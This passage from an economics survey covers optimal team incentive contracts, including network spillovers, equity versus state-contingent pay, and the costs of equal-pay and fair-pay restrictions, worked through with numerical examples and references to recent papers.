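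As $\mu$ approaches $0$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ vanish, and pay depends only on standalone productivity. As $\mu$ approaches $1$, the last term dominates, and pay depends only on complementarity. The traits are squared because each affects pay through both the agent's marginal productivity and his centrality. A modest difference between two agents' traits can therefore justify a large difference in pay.

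Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate this with four agents who have square-root utility. Two are productive, with $k=0.3$ and $\beta=0.15$, and two are collaborative, with $k=0.15$ and $\beta=0.3$. When $\rho$ is close to zero, each productive agent earns about sixteen times as much as each collaborative one, because twice the productivity gives four times the index, and pay under square-root utility is proportional to the square of the index. When $\rho$ is large, the collaborative pair earns much more.

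The formulas for $B_1$ and $B_2$ give the pay ratio for these four agents at any strength of spillovers:

| Spectral radius $\mu$ | Productive agent's pay divided by collaborative agent's pay |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| approaching 1 | 0.06 |

Even weak spillovers lower the ratio a good deal, from 16 to 3.4 when each round of responses is a fifth as large as the one before.

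A principal who overlooks the spillovers would use the contract that is best when $\rho$ is zero. Dasaratha and colleagues compare her profit from this contract with the maximum possible profit when $\rho$ is 3. The gap is small if success is already almost certain, but it grows as the chance of success responds more sharply to performance, until she loses most of the possible profit. So a principal who can vary pay by outcome can still lose a great deal by dividing it wrongly among the agents.

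Dasaratha and colleagues propose testing the formula by regressing pay on $k^2$, $k\beta$ and $\beta^2$ and checking whether complementarity carries more weight in industries with stronger spillovers. They do not run the regression, which would require measuring both traits, and complementarity would probably be the harder one to measure.

### When a stronger link lowers an agent's pay

In the four-agent example, an agent who combines better with others has a higher centrality. This may not hold when each pair of agents has its own link. Suppose three risk-neutral agents have the same standalone productivity. The link between agents 1 and 2 has strength 1, the link between 1 and 3 has strength 0.8, and the link between 2 and 3 varies.

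Under the best contract, all the agents who receive pay have the same productivity and the same centrality. This requires the shares held by an agent's neighbours, weighted by the strength of his links to them, to add up to the same total for every paid agent. This condition determines how the principal divides the bonus.

| Link between 2 and 3 | Agent 1's part of the bonus | Agent 2's part | Agent 3's part |
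|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 36% | 27% |

When the link passes 0.2, agent 3 becomes worth including. He and agent 2 are both neighbours of agent 1, so the principal takes most of agent 3's share from agent 2's. Dasaratha and colleagues find that agent 2's absolute pay also falls at first, and that he can end up worse off after his own link strengthens. The principal never loses from a stronger link, so she may want two people to learn to work together even when one of them would prefer not to.

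### Substitutes and complements

The links above join pairs of agents. In some teams the efforts combine all at once, as on an assembly line where every station matters. Economists often describe such production with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y=\Big(\sum_i\gamma_i a_i^{\rho}\Big)^{\kappa/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

In the production function, the weight $\gamma_i$ measures how important agent $i$ is, $\kappa$ sets the returns to scale, $\rho$ describes how easily one agent's effort can replace another's, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. Dasaratha and colleagues show that when a project either succeeds or fails and the agents are risk-neutral with the same quadratic costs, the best payments to the agents who receive anything are proportional to $\gamma_i^{\sigma}$.

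If one agent has twice the weight of another, the elasticity determines how much more he earns:

| Elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ | Pay ratio when one weight is twice the other |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 (efforts must match) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | only the more important agent earns anything |

When one agent's effort can replace another's, the principal does best to buy most of the effort from the agent whose effort matters most. When the lowest effort limits the team's output, paying one agent to work harder than the rest achieves nothing, so she pays everyone alike. Returns to scale affect the size of the total bonus but not how it is divided.

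The proof relies on performance having no natural unit, so measuring it on a different scale, such as its logarithm in the Cobb–Douglas case, changes neither the outcomes nor the agents' choices. On a suitable scale the agents' efforts add up, so no agent's effort affects a colleague's productivity. Centrality is then the same multiple of productivity for every agent, and the balance condition requires all paid agents to be equally productive on that scale.

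*Optimizing Contracts in Principal-Agent Team Production* (Zuo, 2024) gives two examples in which each agent receives a share of output and effort $a$ costs $a$. If output is $3a_1^{1/3}a_2^{1/3}$, neither agent can produce anything alone, and the principal does best by giving each of them a third. If output is $1.5(a_1^{2/3}+a_2^{2/3})$, the best contract gives one agent two thirds and the other nothing, although the two are identical.

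The second case also shows that a contract can satisfy the balance condition without maximizing the principal's profit. The two agents are identical, so giving each a third satisfies the condition, but the principal earns 0.11 from that contract and 0.22 from paying only one of them. In this example an agent's output rises with the square of his share, so one large share produces more than the same total split between two agents.

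### When one agent's work makes another's easier

Agents can also make each other's work easier, as when a manager gives clear instructions. Edmans, Goldstein and Zhu (2012), in *Contracting With Synergies*, study a project that succeeds with probability $(p_1+p_2)/2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the efforts of two risk-neutral agents. Agent 1's cost of effort is $\tfrac14p_1^2(1-h_{21}p_2)$, where $h_{21}$ is agent 2's influence on him, and agent 2's cost has the same form. To induce these efforts, the principal must pay agent 1 $p_1(1-h_{21}p_2)$ if the project succeeds.

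With revenue of 1 on success, her profit is

$$\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big(1-(p_1+p_2)+(h_{12}+h_{21})\,p_1p_2\Big).$$

Only the sum of the two influences, which Edmans and colleagues call the synergy, appears in it. For a given total effort, the last term is largest when the efforts are equal, so the principal wants both agents to work equally hard, even if only one agent influences the other.

Two agents can exert the same effort and still receive different pay. If agent 1's influence on agent 2 is 0.8 and agent 2 has no influence on agent 1, both exert an effort of 0.306, but agent 1 receives 30.6% of the revenue and agent 2 receives 23.1%. Agent 1's work makes agent 2's job easier, so agent 2 needs less pay to do it. Agent 1 gets no such help, and he ignores the benefit to his colleague when he decides how hard to work, so the principal has to motivate him through pay.

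In a team of three, if the synergy between two agents exceeds the sum of the other two synergies, the third again receives no pay and does no work, even though his effort would directly contribute as much as anyone's. An agent can therefore lose his place because his two colleagues have learned to work better together. When no synergy exceeds the sum of the other two, the optimal efforts follow the same formula as the bonus shares in the three-agent network above, with synergies in place of links.

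Edmans and colleagues apply the model to a chief executive whose work helps two division managers who do little for each other. He should work almost as hard as both managers combined and earn more than either. Lucian Bebchuk, Martijn Cremers and Urs Peyer had interpreted a large pay gap between the chief executive and other senior managers as a sign that he was extracting money from shareholders. The model shows that such a gap can also be efficient, but a test would need some measure of influence. A later version of the paper, Edmans, Goldstein and Zhu (2013), cites a study that links the rise in chief executives' pay to information technology, which led firms to hire more people for non-routine work. The study connects its results to their model because a chief executive does more to reduce workers' cost of effort when the work is non-routine, but this is indirect evidence at best.

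They also argue that complementarities in production are different. In their example the chance of success is $a(p_1+p_2)/2+b\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, and each agent receives a quarter of the revenue whatever $b$ is. A larger $b$ makes each agent more productive, so he works harder for the same share.

That result depends on the production function, as Edmans and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, doubling both efforts doubles the chance of success, so with quadratic costs the best total share is always one half. For the engineer and the assistant, doubling both efforts more than doubles performance, and the best total share is 59% of revenue, up from 50% if the assistant's help were worthless. In both models the principal, unlike the agents, takes into account the extra work that each agent's effort draws from his colleague, so complementarities in production can affect pay as well.

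### What the balance condition assumes

Everything above assumes that efforts affect outcomes only through a single number, team performance. Suppose instead that a restaurant's owner sees separate complaints about the food and the service. Complaints about the food are evidence that the cook did badly but little evidence about the waiter, so the best contract would cut the cook's pay more. Which of the two is paid more could then depend on the outcome. Dasaratha and colleagues expect some form of balance condition to hold in such cases, with extra terms for what can be inferred about each person from the outcome. Much of the research that followed Holmström's 1982 paper on teams studies how a principal can use such information.

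The proof also assumes that a small change in pay leads to a small change in effort. This can fail if an agent is indifferent between his current effort and a much lower one, because taking a little money from him may then make him stop working. The principal can still compare the shifts that leave him willing to work, so a weaker condition holds for those. Dasaratha and colleagues give circumstances in which the problem does not arise:

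- The likelihood ratio rises with revenue.
- As performance improves, the chance of ending up at or below any given revenue falls at a rate that never speeds up.
- No agent's effort becomes more productive as he supplies more of it.

Another assumption is that the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal. With Cobb–Douglas production, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody works, because one idle agent makes everyone else's effort useless.

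A principal who fears that neither agent will work may have to pay them differently. Suppose that a project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither of two agents works, 0.4 if one does and 0.8 if both do, and that working costs each of them 1. If each expects the other to work, a bonus of 2.5 each is enough to keep both working, since each adds 0.4 to the chance of success. But if each expects the other to idle, working raises his expected bonus by only 0.5, so neither works. To prevent this, the principal must offer one agent 5, so that he works whatever he expects the other to do, and then 2.5 is enough for the other. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that identical agents may need unequal pay for this reason. The contract she wants then no longer follows the rule that equal agents stand equally in the balance condition.

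The principal also has to know the spillovers. Dasaratha and colleagues show that small errors in measuring them do little harm when spillovers are moderate, but can mislead her when spillovers are strong and the team consists of nearly separate groups. Suppose two pairs of agents work independently, all with the same standalone productivity. Each round of responses is 0.96 times the previous one in the first pair and 0.95 times in the second. Productivity times centrality is then about 15,600 for a member of the first pair and 8,000 for a member of the second. If she measures the two factors as 0.95 and 0.97 but observes everyone's marginal productivity correctly, she calculates 12,500 and 13,300 and wrongly moves pay to the second pair. Strong connections between the groups remove this danger, because she is then no longer choosing between separate teams with nearly identical responses.

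## Does the ranking of agents change when only equity is allowed?

With fully state-contingent pay, the principal chooses the size of the team's bonus pool at each revenue level and how to divide it. With equity, she chooses only each agent's share $\theta_i$ of revenue, which is the same at every revenue level. An agent who earns more than a colleague at one revenue level therefore earns more at all of them. But the agent with the largest share may not be the one who would earn the most under fully state-contingent pay.

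### One condition instead of many

Suppose the principal raises agent $i$'s share by a small amount $\varepsilon$. His pay rises by $\varepsilon v_s$ in every outcome, which adds $\varepsilon v_s u_i'(\theta_i v_s)$ to his utility there. Multiplying by $P_s'$ and adding up over the outcomes gives the increase in his marginal reward. His marginal productivity $\alpha_i$ and the curvature of his cost $C_i''$ turn that into extra effort, and his centrality $c_i$ turns the effort into team performance, just as in the unrestricted case. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that at the best equity contract the combined effect is the same for every agent who holds a share:

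$$\frac{\alpha_i\,c_i}{C_i''(a_i)}\sum_s P_s'(Y)\,v_s\,u_i'(\theta_i v_s)=\lambda.$$

The proof is the one for the unrestricted contract, except that the principal now moves equity between agents.

Under the unrestricted contract, the principal can move money between two agents in one outcome alone, so each outcome has its own condition. Moving equity changes the agents' pay in all outcomes at once, so the equity contract has only one condition, which weights each outcome by $P_s'v_s$. Outcomes with higher revenue count for more because a share pays more in them, and outcomes that become less likely as performance improves count negatively.

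If the agent is risk-neutral, $u_i'$ is 1 and the sum equals $R'$, the rate at which expected revenue rises with performance. If he is risk-averse, the sum also depends on the size of his share and how quickly his marginal utility falls.

Dasaratha and colleagues point out that the two balance conditions generally differ. They leave open when the two contracts still rank the agents alike, but the answer can be derived from their model. The comparisons below are such derivations, not theorems in their paper.

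### Agents with the same power utility

Suppose every agent has the utility function $u(w)=w^b$, with $b$ between 0 and 1. Write $\kappa_i=\alpha_i c_i/C_i''$ for agent $i$'s index. The unrestricted condition for outcome $s$ is $\kappa_i\,b\,\tau_i(s)^{b-1}=\lambda_s$, so

$$\tau_i(s)\;\propto\;\kappa_i^{1/(1-b)}$$

in every outcome. In the equity condition, the share can be taken out of the sum:

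$$\kappa_i\,b\,\theta_i^{\,b-1}\sum_s P_s'v_s^{\,b}=\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_i\;\propto\;\kappa_i^{1/(1-b)}.$$

Both contracts divide the pool by the same rule, but the pool depends on revenue differently. With equity it is proportional to revenue, and with the unrestricted contract it is proportional to the likelihood ratio raised to the power $1/(1-b)$.

The engineer and the assistant with square-root utility illustrate this. In the project with revenues of 0, 10 and 20, at a team performance of 0.2, an engineer with twice the assistant's index earned four times as much in both outcomes. The next table adds the equity contract that gives each of them the same incentive.

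| | Assistant at 10 | Assistant at 20 | Engineer at 10 | Engineer at 20 | Expected total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 7.29 | 1.53 |
| Equity | 0.73 | 1.45 | 2.90 | 5.81 | 1.56 |

The engineer still earns four times as much as the assistant, with a share of 29% compared with 7.3%. Equity costs the principal about 2% more in pay than a fully state-contingent contract.

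The indices depend on how hard everyone works, so the shared rule gives the same division only if the team performs equally well under both contracts. In that case the division is identical. With power utility, doubling all of an agent's payments multiplies his marginal reward $M_i$ by $2^b$. The cheapest way to give him that reward therefore costs $k\,M_i^{1/b}$, where $k$ depends on the form of the contract and on team performance but not on the agent. The principal's total bill is

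$$k\sum_i M_i^{1/b}.$$

The agents' efforts depend only on their marginal rewards. To reach a given performance as cheaply as possible, the principal has to minimise the same sum under either contract. The only difference is that $k$ is larger under equity.

When the agents share a utility function that is not a power function, both contracts rank them by the index if every outcome that brings in revenue becomes more likely as performance improves. In that case, the sum in the equity condition falls as an agent's share rises, so an agent with a higher index must hold a larger share. The gaps in pay can still differ between the two contracts. With constant absolute risk aversion, the unrestricted contract pays the engineer a fixed sum more than the assistant in every outcome where both are paid, whereas under equity the difference grows in proportion to revenue.

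### How a higher price can reverse the ranking

When agents are risk-neutral ($b=1$), the principal pays the price of incentives times the sum of the marginal rewards. Restricting contracts to equity raises this price by the same proportion for every agent, so the cheapest way to divide marginal rewards among agents to reach a given performance does not change. For example, in the project with revenues of 0, 10 and 20, the price at a performance of 0.2 rises from 0.367 to 0.478 per unit of marginal reward.

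However, the principal also chooses the level of performance, and she generally chooses a lower level when incentives cost more. She never chooses a higher one if the extra cost of using equity, the gap between the two prices times the total marginal reward, grows with performance. Complementarities between agents matter less when everyone works less, so the best division can change with the level of performance.

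Consider a specialist, agent 1, who works alone, and two collaborators, agents 2 and 3, who help each other:

$$Y=a_1+0.8\,(a_2+a_3)+2\,a_2a_3.$$

All three are risk-neutral, and effort $a$ costs each of them $a^2/2$. Revenue is 0, 0.7 or 1.4, with probabilities $0.80-0.60Y$, $0.15+0.30Y$ and $0.05+0.30Y$. Expected revenue is $0.175+0.63Y$. The price of incentives is $0.167+Y$ with a bonus paid only at the highest revenue and $0.278+Y$ with equity.

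If the principal gives the specialist a marginal reward of $M$, his effort is $M$ and so is team performance. If she splits the same total equally between the collaborators, each of them chooses the effort $a=\tfrac{M}{2}(0.8+2a)$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$Y=0.32\left(\frac{1}{(1-M)^2}-1\right).$$

| Total marginal reward | Performance if the specialist gets it all | Performance if the collaborators share it |
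|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The specialist produces more than the collaborators when the total reward is below about 0.25, and less when it is above. Splitting the reward unequally between the collaborators always produces less than splitting it equally. The collaborators' performance rises at an increasing rate with their reward, so the principal always does better by giving the whole reward to either the specialist or the collaborators than by rewarding all three agents.

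The principal's profit is $0.175+0.63Y-M(k+Y)$, where $k$ is 0.167 or 0.278. Choosing the best $M$ in each case gives the next table.

| Contract | Who earns incentive pay | Pay | Team performance | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Specialist | 0.77 at revenue 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.229 |
| Unrestricted | Collaborators | 0.63 each at revenue 1.4 | 0.50 | **0.240** |
| Equity | Specialist | 28% share | 0.18 | **0.206** |
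| Equity | Collaborators | 24% share each | 0.34 | 0.202 |

With an unrestricted contract, the principal pays the collaborators and gives the specialist nothing. With equity, she pays the specialist and gives the collaborators nothing. Her profit without incentives is 0.175, and relative to that baseline, the restriction to equity removes about half of the gain from incentive pay. She would have lost slightly more if she had kept paying the collaborators and replaced their bonuses with shares.

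The balance conditions don't determine which team the principal should choose, because paying either one satisfies them. In both cases, moving a little pay to the other team would lower performance, so she has to compare the profits from the two options.

The ranking also reverses if the only restriction is that neither side's payoff may fall as revenue rises. The unrestricted bonuses violate this restriction because they add up to 1.25, which leaves the principal 0.15 when revenue is 1.4, although she keeps 0.7 when revenue is 0.7. Under the restriction, her best contract is an option that gives the specialist all revenue above 0.7. It earns her 0.228, compared with 0.221 from the best contract with the collaborators. A bonus large enough to make the collaborators worthwhile requires paying out nearly all the revenue in the best outcome.

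The shift towards the specialist fits a more general result of Dasaratha and colleagues. In their model of productive and collaborative agents, weaker spillovers move pay towards those who are productive on their own. Each spillover is proportional to an agent's marginal reward, so a principal who provides weaker incentives also weakens the spillovers. However, the agents in their numerical example have square-root utility, in which case the restriction to equity may cost the principal so little that she barely changes her target.

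### Teams in which the division never changes

The reversal can occur only if the best division of pay among the agents depends on how much total incentive the principal provides. In some standard models it does not. In the constant-elasticity model, for example, the best pay ratios depend only on the elasticity and the agents' weights in production, so the same ratios maximize performance for any total marginal reward. The principal pays less in total when she has to use equity, but each agent's fraction of the total stays the same.

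The same is true of a network of equally productive collaborators, which Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023), in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, study in detail. Their project succeeds or fails, so an equity contract is optimal. The agents are risk-neutral, their costs are quadratic, and team performance is

$$Y=\sum_i a_i+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,a_i a_j,$$

where $G_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between agents $i$ and $j$ and $\beta$ scales all the links. At the best contract, the agents who hold equity have **balanced neighbourhood equity**: the sum

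$$\sum_j G_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

is the same for each of them. The same condition divided the bonus in the earlier three-agent network.

In that network, the link is 1 between agents 1 and 2, 0.8 between agents 1 and 3, and 0.4 between agents 2 and 3. Agents 1, 2 and 3 receive 45.2%, 38.7% and 16.1% of the pool. Weighted by link strength, the shares of agent 1's collaborators sum to $1\times38.7+0.8\times16.1=51.6$. The sum is $1\times45.2+0.4\times16.1=51.6$ for agent 2 and $0.8\times45.2+0.4\times38.7=51.6$ for agent 3, so all three have equally motivated collaborators.

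Efforts are therefore proportional to shares. An agent's effort equals his marginal reward times his marginal productivity, which depends on how hard his collaborators work. If every agent's collaborators are equally motivated, all agents have the same marginal productivity, and their efforts differ only because their shares do.

The condition holds whatever total the principal gives away, and Dasaratha and colleagues prove that neither the set of shareholders nor the ratios between their shares depend on $\beta$. For a given total, performance rises with the common neighbourhood sum, so the principal chooses the division that makes this sum largest. Doubling every share doubles the sum for every division, so the best division stays the same, and $\beta$ does not affect the sum.

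The ranking of agents is therefore the same under both contracts when revenue can take more than two values. The unrestricted contract gives risk-neutral agents bonuses at the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, and equity gives them shares. Either way, the principal wants the most performance from a given total of marginal rewards, so she chooses the same agents and pays them in the same ratios. The October 2023 version of the paper by Dasaratha and colleagues confirms this for equity, since its results carry over to other kinds of monetary output if the principal must use fixed shares. The reversal in the earlier example was possible because the specialist was more productive alone than either collaborator, with a coefficient of 1 against 0.8.

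Several groups of agents may satisfy balanced neighbourhood equity, so the condition alone does not determine who should hold shares. In the best group, any two shareholders either collaborate directly or have a shareholding collaborator in common. If all links are equally strong, one optimal choice for the principal is to pick the largest group whose members all collaborate with each other and divide the pool equally among them.

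Sometimes the model does not determine a ranking. Suppose ten people sit in a circle, and each collaborates with everyone except the person directly opposite. If the principal gives each of them a tenth of the pool, each person's eight collaborators hold 80% of it. If she instead gives a fifth to one person from each opposite pair, each recipient collaborates with the other four, who also hold 80%. Both contracts earn her the same profit, but the second gives half the team nothing.

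### Agents with different attitudes to risk

When agents differ in risk aversion, equity can change the ranking even if the principal keeps the same performance target. Take the project with revenues of 0, 10 and 20 again, with two agents who differ only in risk aversion. One is cautious, with utility $2\sqrt{w}$, and the other is risk-neutral. Both have effort cost $a^2/2$. Neither affects the other's productivity, and performance is $Y=(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt{8}$. To reach a performance of 0.2, the principal must give them marginal rewards that add up to 1.6.

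Their indices are equal, so the unrestricted contract equalises their marginal utilities wherever both earn something. The risk-neutral agent earns his whole bonus at revenue 20, where incentives are cheapest. His marginal utility is always 1, so the cautious agent, whose marginal utility is $1/\sqrt{w}$, must be paid exactly 1 at that revenue. At revenue 10, the cautious agent gets 0.27 as partial insurance.

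With equity, the cautious agent's share $\theta$ must satisfy $0.3\,(\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{20})/\sqrt{\theta}=9$, where 9 is the value of the sum for his risk-neutral colleague. His share is therefore 6.5%, and his colleague needs 4.8% for the team to reach its target.

| | Cautious agent at 10 | Cautious agent at 20 | Cautious agent on average | Risk-neutral agent at 10 | Risk-neutral agent at 20 | Risk-neutral agent on average |
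|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Equity | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Under the unrestricted contract, the cautious agent earns more than the risk-neutral agent at revenue 10 but less than half as much at revenue 20, and the risk-neutral agent earns more on average. With equity, the ranking cannot change with revenue, and the cautious agent earns more at both revenue levels.

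Equity raises the cost of motivating the risk-neutral agent by 30%, because it pays him in an outcome where he would otherwise earn nothing. The cost of motivating the cautious agent rises by only 2%, because his best contract already spreads his pay across outcomes. The principal therefore shifts incentives towards the cautious agent. If she also lowered the performance target, she would at first cut only the risk-neutral agent's share, because the condition that fixes the cautious agent's share at 6.5% does not depend on the target.

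### Equal pay within the team

Many organisations limit how much pay may differ between people. When a project can only succeed or fail, restricting contracts to equity costs the principal nothing, so this setting isolates the cost of treating agents alike.

Suppose each of $n$ risk-neutral agents either works or does not. The smallest share that makes an agent work is his cost divided by what his work adds to the chance of success. An unconstrained principal pays each agent she hires that share. If she must pay them all equally, each gets the largest share that any of them needs. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equal-Pay Contracts* that the ratio of the best unconstrained profit to the best equal-pay profit can grow in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$, but no faster.

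The loss can grow even when the agents' contributions add up, as an example in Ding, Li and Sun's *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) shows. Suppose 1,023 agents form ten groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Each group adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success and needs 2.5% of the revenue in total, so the one person in the first group needs 2.5% and each of the 512 in the last group needs about 0.005%. If the principal pays each person what he needs, she hires all of them for 25% of revenue, the project always succeeds, and she keeps 75%.

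With equal pay, everyone must earn as much as the neediest person on the team.

| Hired at equal pay | People | Total share paid out | Chance of success | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.098 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | 3 | 7.5% | 20% | 0.185 |
| Groups 1 to 3 | 7 | 17.5% | 30% | 0.248 |
| Groups 1 to 4 | 15 | 37.5% | 40% | 0.250 |
| Groups 1 to 5 | 31 | 77.5% | 50% | 0.113 |

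Each further group doubles total pay but adds the same 10 points. The principal can earn slightly more than 0.25 by hiring part of the fourth group, but she still loses about two thirds of her unconstrained profit. The loss grows slowly with the size of the team. With about a million agents in twenty groups, and the same 25% total, she earns about 0.16 under equal pay. A thousandfold increase in the number of agents therefore raises the ratio of unconstrained profit to equal-pay profit from about 3 to 4.6.

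Ding and colleagues also show why the loss cannot be much worse, as long as no agent adds more to the chance of success when others work too. They list the agents from highest to lowest unconstrained pay and split the list into groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on. If the principal hires only one group and pays everyone in it the group's highest rate, she spends no more than she did on the whole team, because the group's top earner and the agents in earlier groups are at least as numerous and all earned at least that rate. The groups' chances of success when hired separately add up to at least the whole team's, so at least one group earns her at least the original profit divided by the number of groups, which is about $\log_2 n$. Ding and colleagues conjectured that the worst-case loss actually grows as $\log n/\log\log n$, and the theorem of Feldman and colleagues confirms it.

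Letting pay vary within limits greatly reduces the principal's worst possible loss. In a large team of $n$ agents, a principal who may pay one agent up to $\sqrt n$ times as much as another can always earn at least a third of the unconstrained profit. With two agents and a maximum pay ratio of $r$, the unconstrained profit is at most $1+1/\sqrt{r+1}$ times the constrained one. The worst possible loss is therefore 41% with equal pay, 33% with a maximum ratio of three, and 24% with a maximum ratio of nine. Ding and colleagues mention that the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain use pay ratios between three and nine.

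### Fair pay that is not equal

*Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) calls a contract fair if no team member would gain by swapping shares with another, once everyone has adjusted their effort. A fair contract need not pay everyone the same. In the paper's example, two agents each have an effort cost of 0.05. The first adds 0.5 to the chance of success and the second adds 0.25. The cheapest shares that make them both work are 10% and 20%, so the less productive agent gets twice the share. This contract is unfair because, if they swapped, the second agent would stop working but the first agent's expected payoff would still rise from 0.025 to 0.05.

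| Rule | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10% | 20% | 0.525 |
| Fair | 13.3% | 20% | 0.500 |
| Equal pay | 20% | 20% | 0.450 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the best fair contract sets a minimum share and pays each agent either that minimum or the share needed to get him to work, whichever is larger. Raising the first agent's share to 13.3% is enough to remove his gain from swapping, although he still earns less than his colleague. With at most one exception, no agent in a fair team earns more than twice as much as another.

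The best fair contract can earn at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. The unconstrained optimum can out-earn equal pay by a factor that grows with the size of the team, so its advantage over fair contracts must grow at the same rate. Allowing one exception to the twofold limit does not help enough when a large team needs many different levels of pay.

Even if the principal can see whether each agent succeeded at his own task and pay him for that result alone, treating agents identically can reduce her profit. *Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that pay every successful agent the same amount, which may depend on how many agents succeed. With limited liability, the principal's profit can be smaller than the total surplus by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest chances of success.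 If payments can be negative and all the agents have different chances of success, she can capture the whole surplus.

### One contract for each job category

Employers more often set common terms for a job category than for a whole team. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila, 2025) studies this case with linear contracts, which pay each worker a share of output plus a fixed payment that may be negative. Output is the sum of the workers' efforts plus normally distributed noise, the workers are risk-averse, and each worker's effort lowers the cost of effort for certain colleagues. The paper measures a worker's centrality by counting all the direct and indirect ways the worker influences others.

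Even when the employer can tailor each contract, the most central worker does not always get the largest share. Suppose five workers stand in a line and each influences the next. The first worker is the most central, but when output is not very risky, the middle worker gets the largest share. The first worker influences people whom others already motivate, so motivating them further is more expensive. The middle worker's influence is more local and overlaps less with his colleagues' influence. When output is risky enough, every unit of incentive pay requires a large risk premium, so the employer concentrates incentives on the most influential workers, and more central workers get larger shares.

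A common contract for each category prevents the firm from making these distinctions. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues show that when peer effects are weak relative to risk, the loss of surplus is proportional to

$$\sum_k n_k\,\mathrm{Var}(b_k),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of workers in category $k$ and $\mathrm{Var}(b_k)$ is the variance of their centralities. Differences between categories cost nothing, because the firm can still set different terms for each category. In simulations on random networks, the loss also rises roughly in line with this sum when peer effects are stronger.

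For example, suppose a supervisor makes work easier for three assistants, who influence nobody. With a peer effect of 0.2 and a risk cost ($r\sigma^2$, risk aversion times the variance of output) of 1, the formulas in the paper give the supervisor a share of 85% and each assistant 50%. The shares can add up to more than 100% because the workers pay the firm a fixed fee in return. If all four have the same job title, each gets a share of 58% and total surplus falls by about 6%. If the supervisor has a separate job title, the loss disappears, because the three assistants are equally central and would get identical contracts anyway.

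## Can fixed shares come close to the first best?

The comparisons so far are between equity and the best contract that limited liability allows, and both usually fall short of the first best. Economists know several ways to close that gap, but equity can replicate few of them. They rely on the agent's money, very harsh penalties or output that reveals who shirked.

The example throughout is a project in which an agent's effort $a$ adds $a$ to expected revenue and costs him $a^2/2$. The first-best effort is 1, with a surplus of 1/2. If the agent receives a share $\theta$ of revenue, he chooses $a=\theta$. The principal does best to give him a share of one half, as with any quadratic cost. She then earns 1/4, half of the first-best surplus.

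### Selling the project

A risk-neutral agent who has 1/2 can buy the project for that amount, which gives the principal the whole surplus, as in the earlier examples. The sale is a linear contract with a constant term, in which the agent gets a 100% share and pays a fee of 1/2. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes it as renting the technology to the agent.

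Harris and Raviv show that no contract beats such a sale, and the result has a short proof. Suppose the principal earns $c$ on average under some other contract, which may even depend on observed effort. If she instead sells the project for $c$, she gets that amount for certain, so she is no worse off even if she dislikes risk. The agent can work as before and earn the same on average, so he is no worse off either, and he may gain by changing his effort.

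The principal therefore loses nothing by using a linear contract when limited liability allows the fee. Even if the agent has only part of the money, she can earn most of the first-best surplus. With a half share, the agent has 1/8 left after his effort cost, so she can charge up to 1/8 without changing his effort. If he has more, she raises the fee and the share together. An agent with 1/4, half the full price, gets a 71% share, and the principal earns 0.457, which is 91% of the first-best surplus.

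If the agent is risk-averse, the principal does better to keep part of the revenue herself. Suppose revenue is effort plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the agent has constant absolute risk aversion $r$. A share $\theta$ then costs him $r\sigma^2\theta^2/2$ in risk. Holmström gives the best linear contract, with a constant allowed, as

$$\theta^*=\frac{1}{1+r\sigma^2 C''},$$

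where $C''$, the curvature of the effort cost, is 1 here. With a quadratic cost this contract secures exactly the fraction $\theta^*$ of the first-best surplus. If $r$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 1, the agent gets a half share, and the two sides together have 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Penalties for very bad results

Without noise, the principal could get the first best by paying 1/2 when revenue reaches 1 and nothing otherwise. The agent's pay would be certain if he did his job, so his attitude to risk would not matter. With equity, the principal would still earn only 1/4, because a share rewards the first half of the work as well as the second.

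Holmström points out that some noise is harmless. If revenue is effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then revenue below 1 proves that the agent chose less than the first-best effort. The principal can pay a fixed wage and punish him only if revenue falls below 1. An agent who shirks slightly is usually not caught, so the punishment must be large. If he is risk-neutral, it must cut his pay by at least 1, which is twice the cost of first-best effort.

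When revenue is normally distributed, no revenue figure proves that the agent shirked, but a very low one comes close to proof because the likelihood ratio of revenue $x$, $(x-a)/\sigma^2$, falls without limit as $x$ falls. Mirrlees used this to design a contract that pays a fixed wage unless revenue drops below a cut-off, in which case the agent pays a large penalty.

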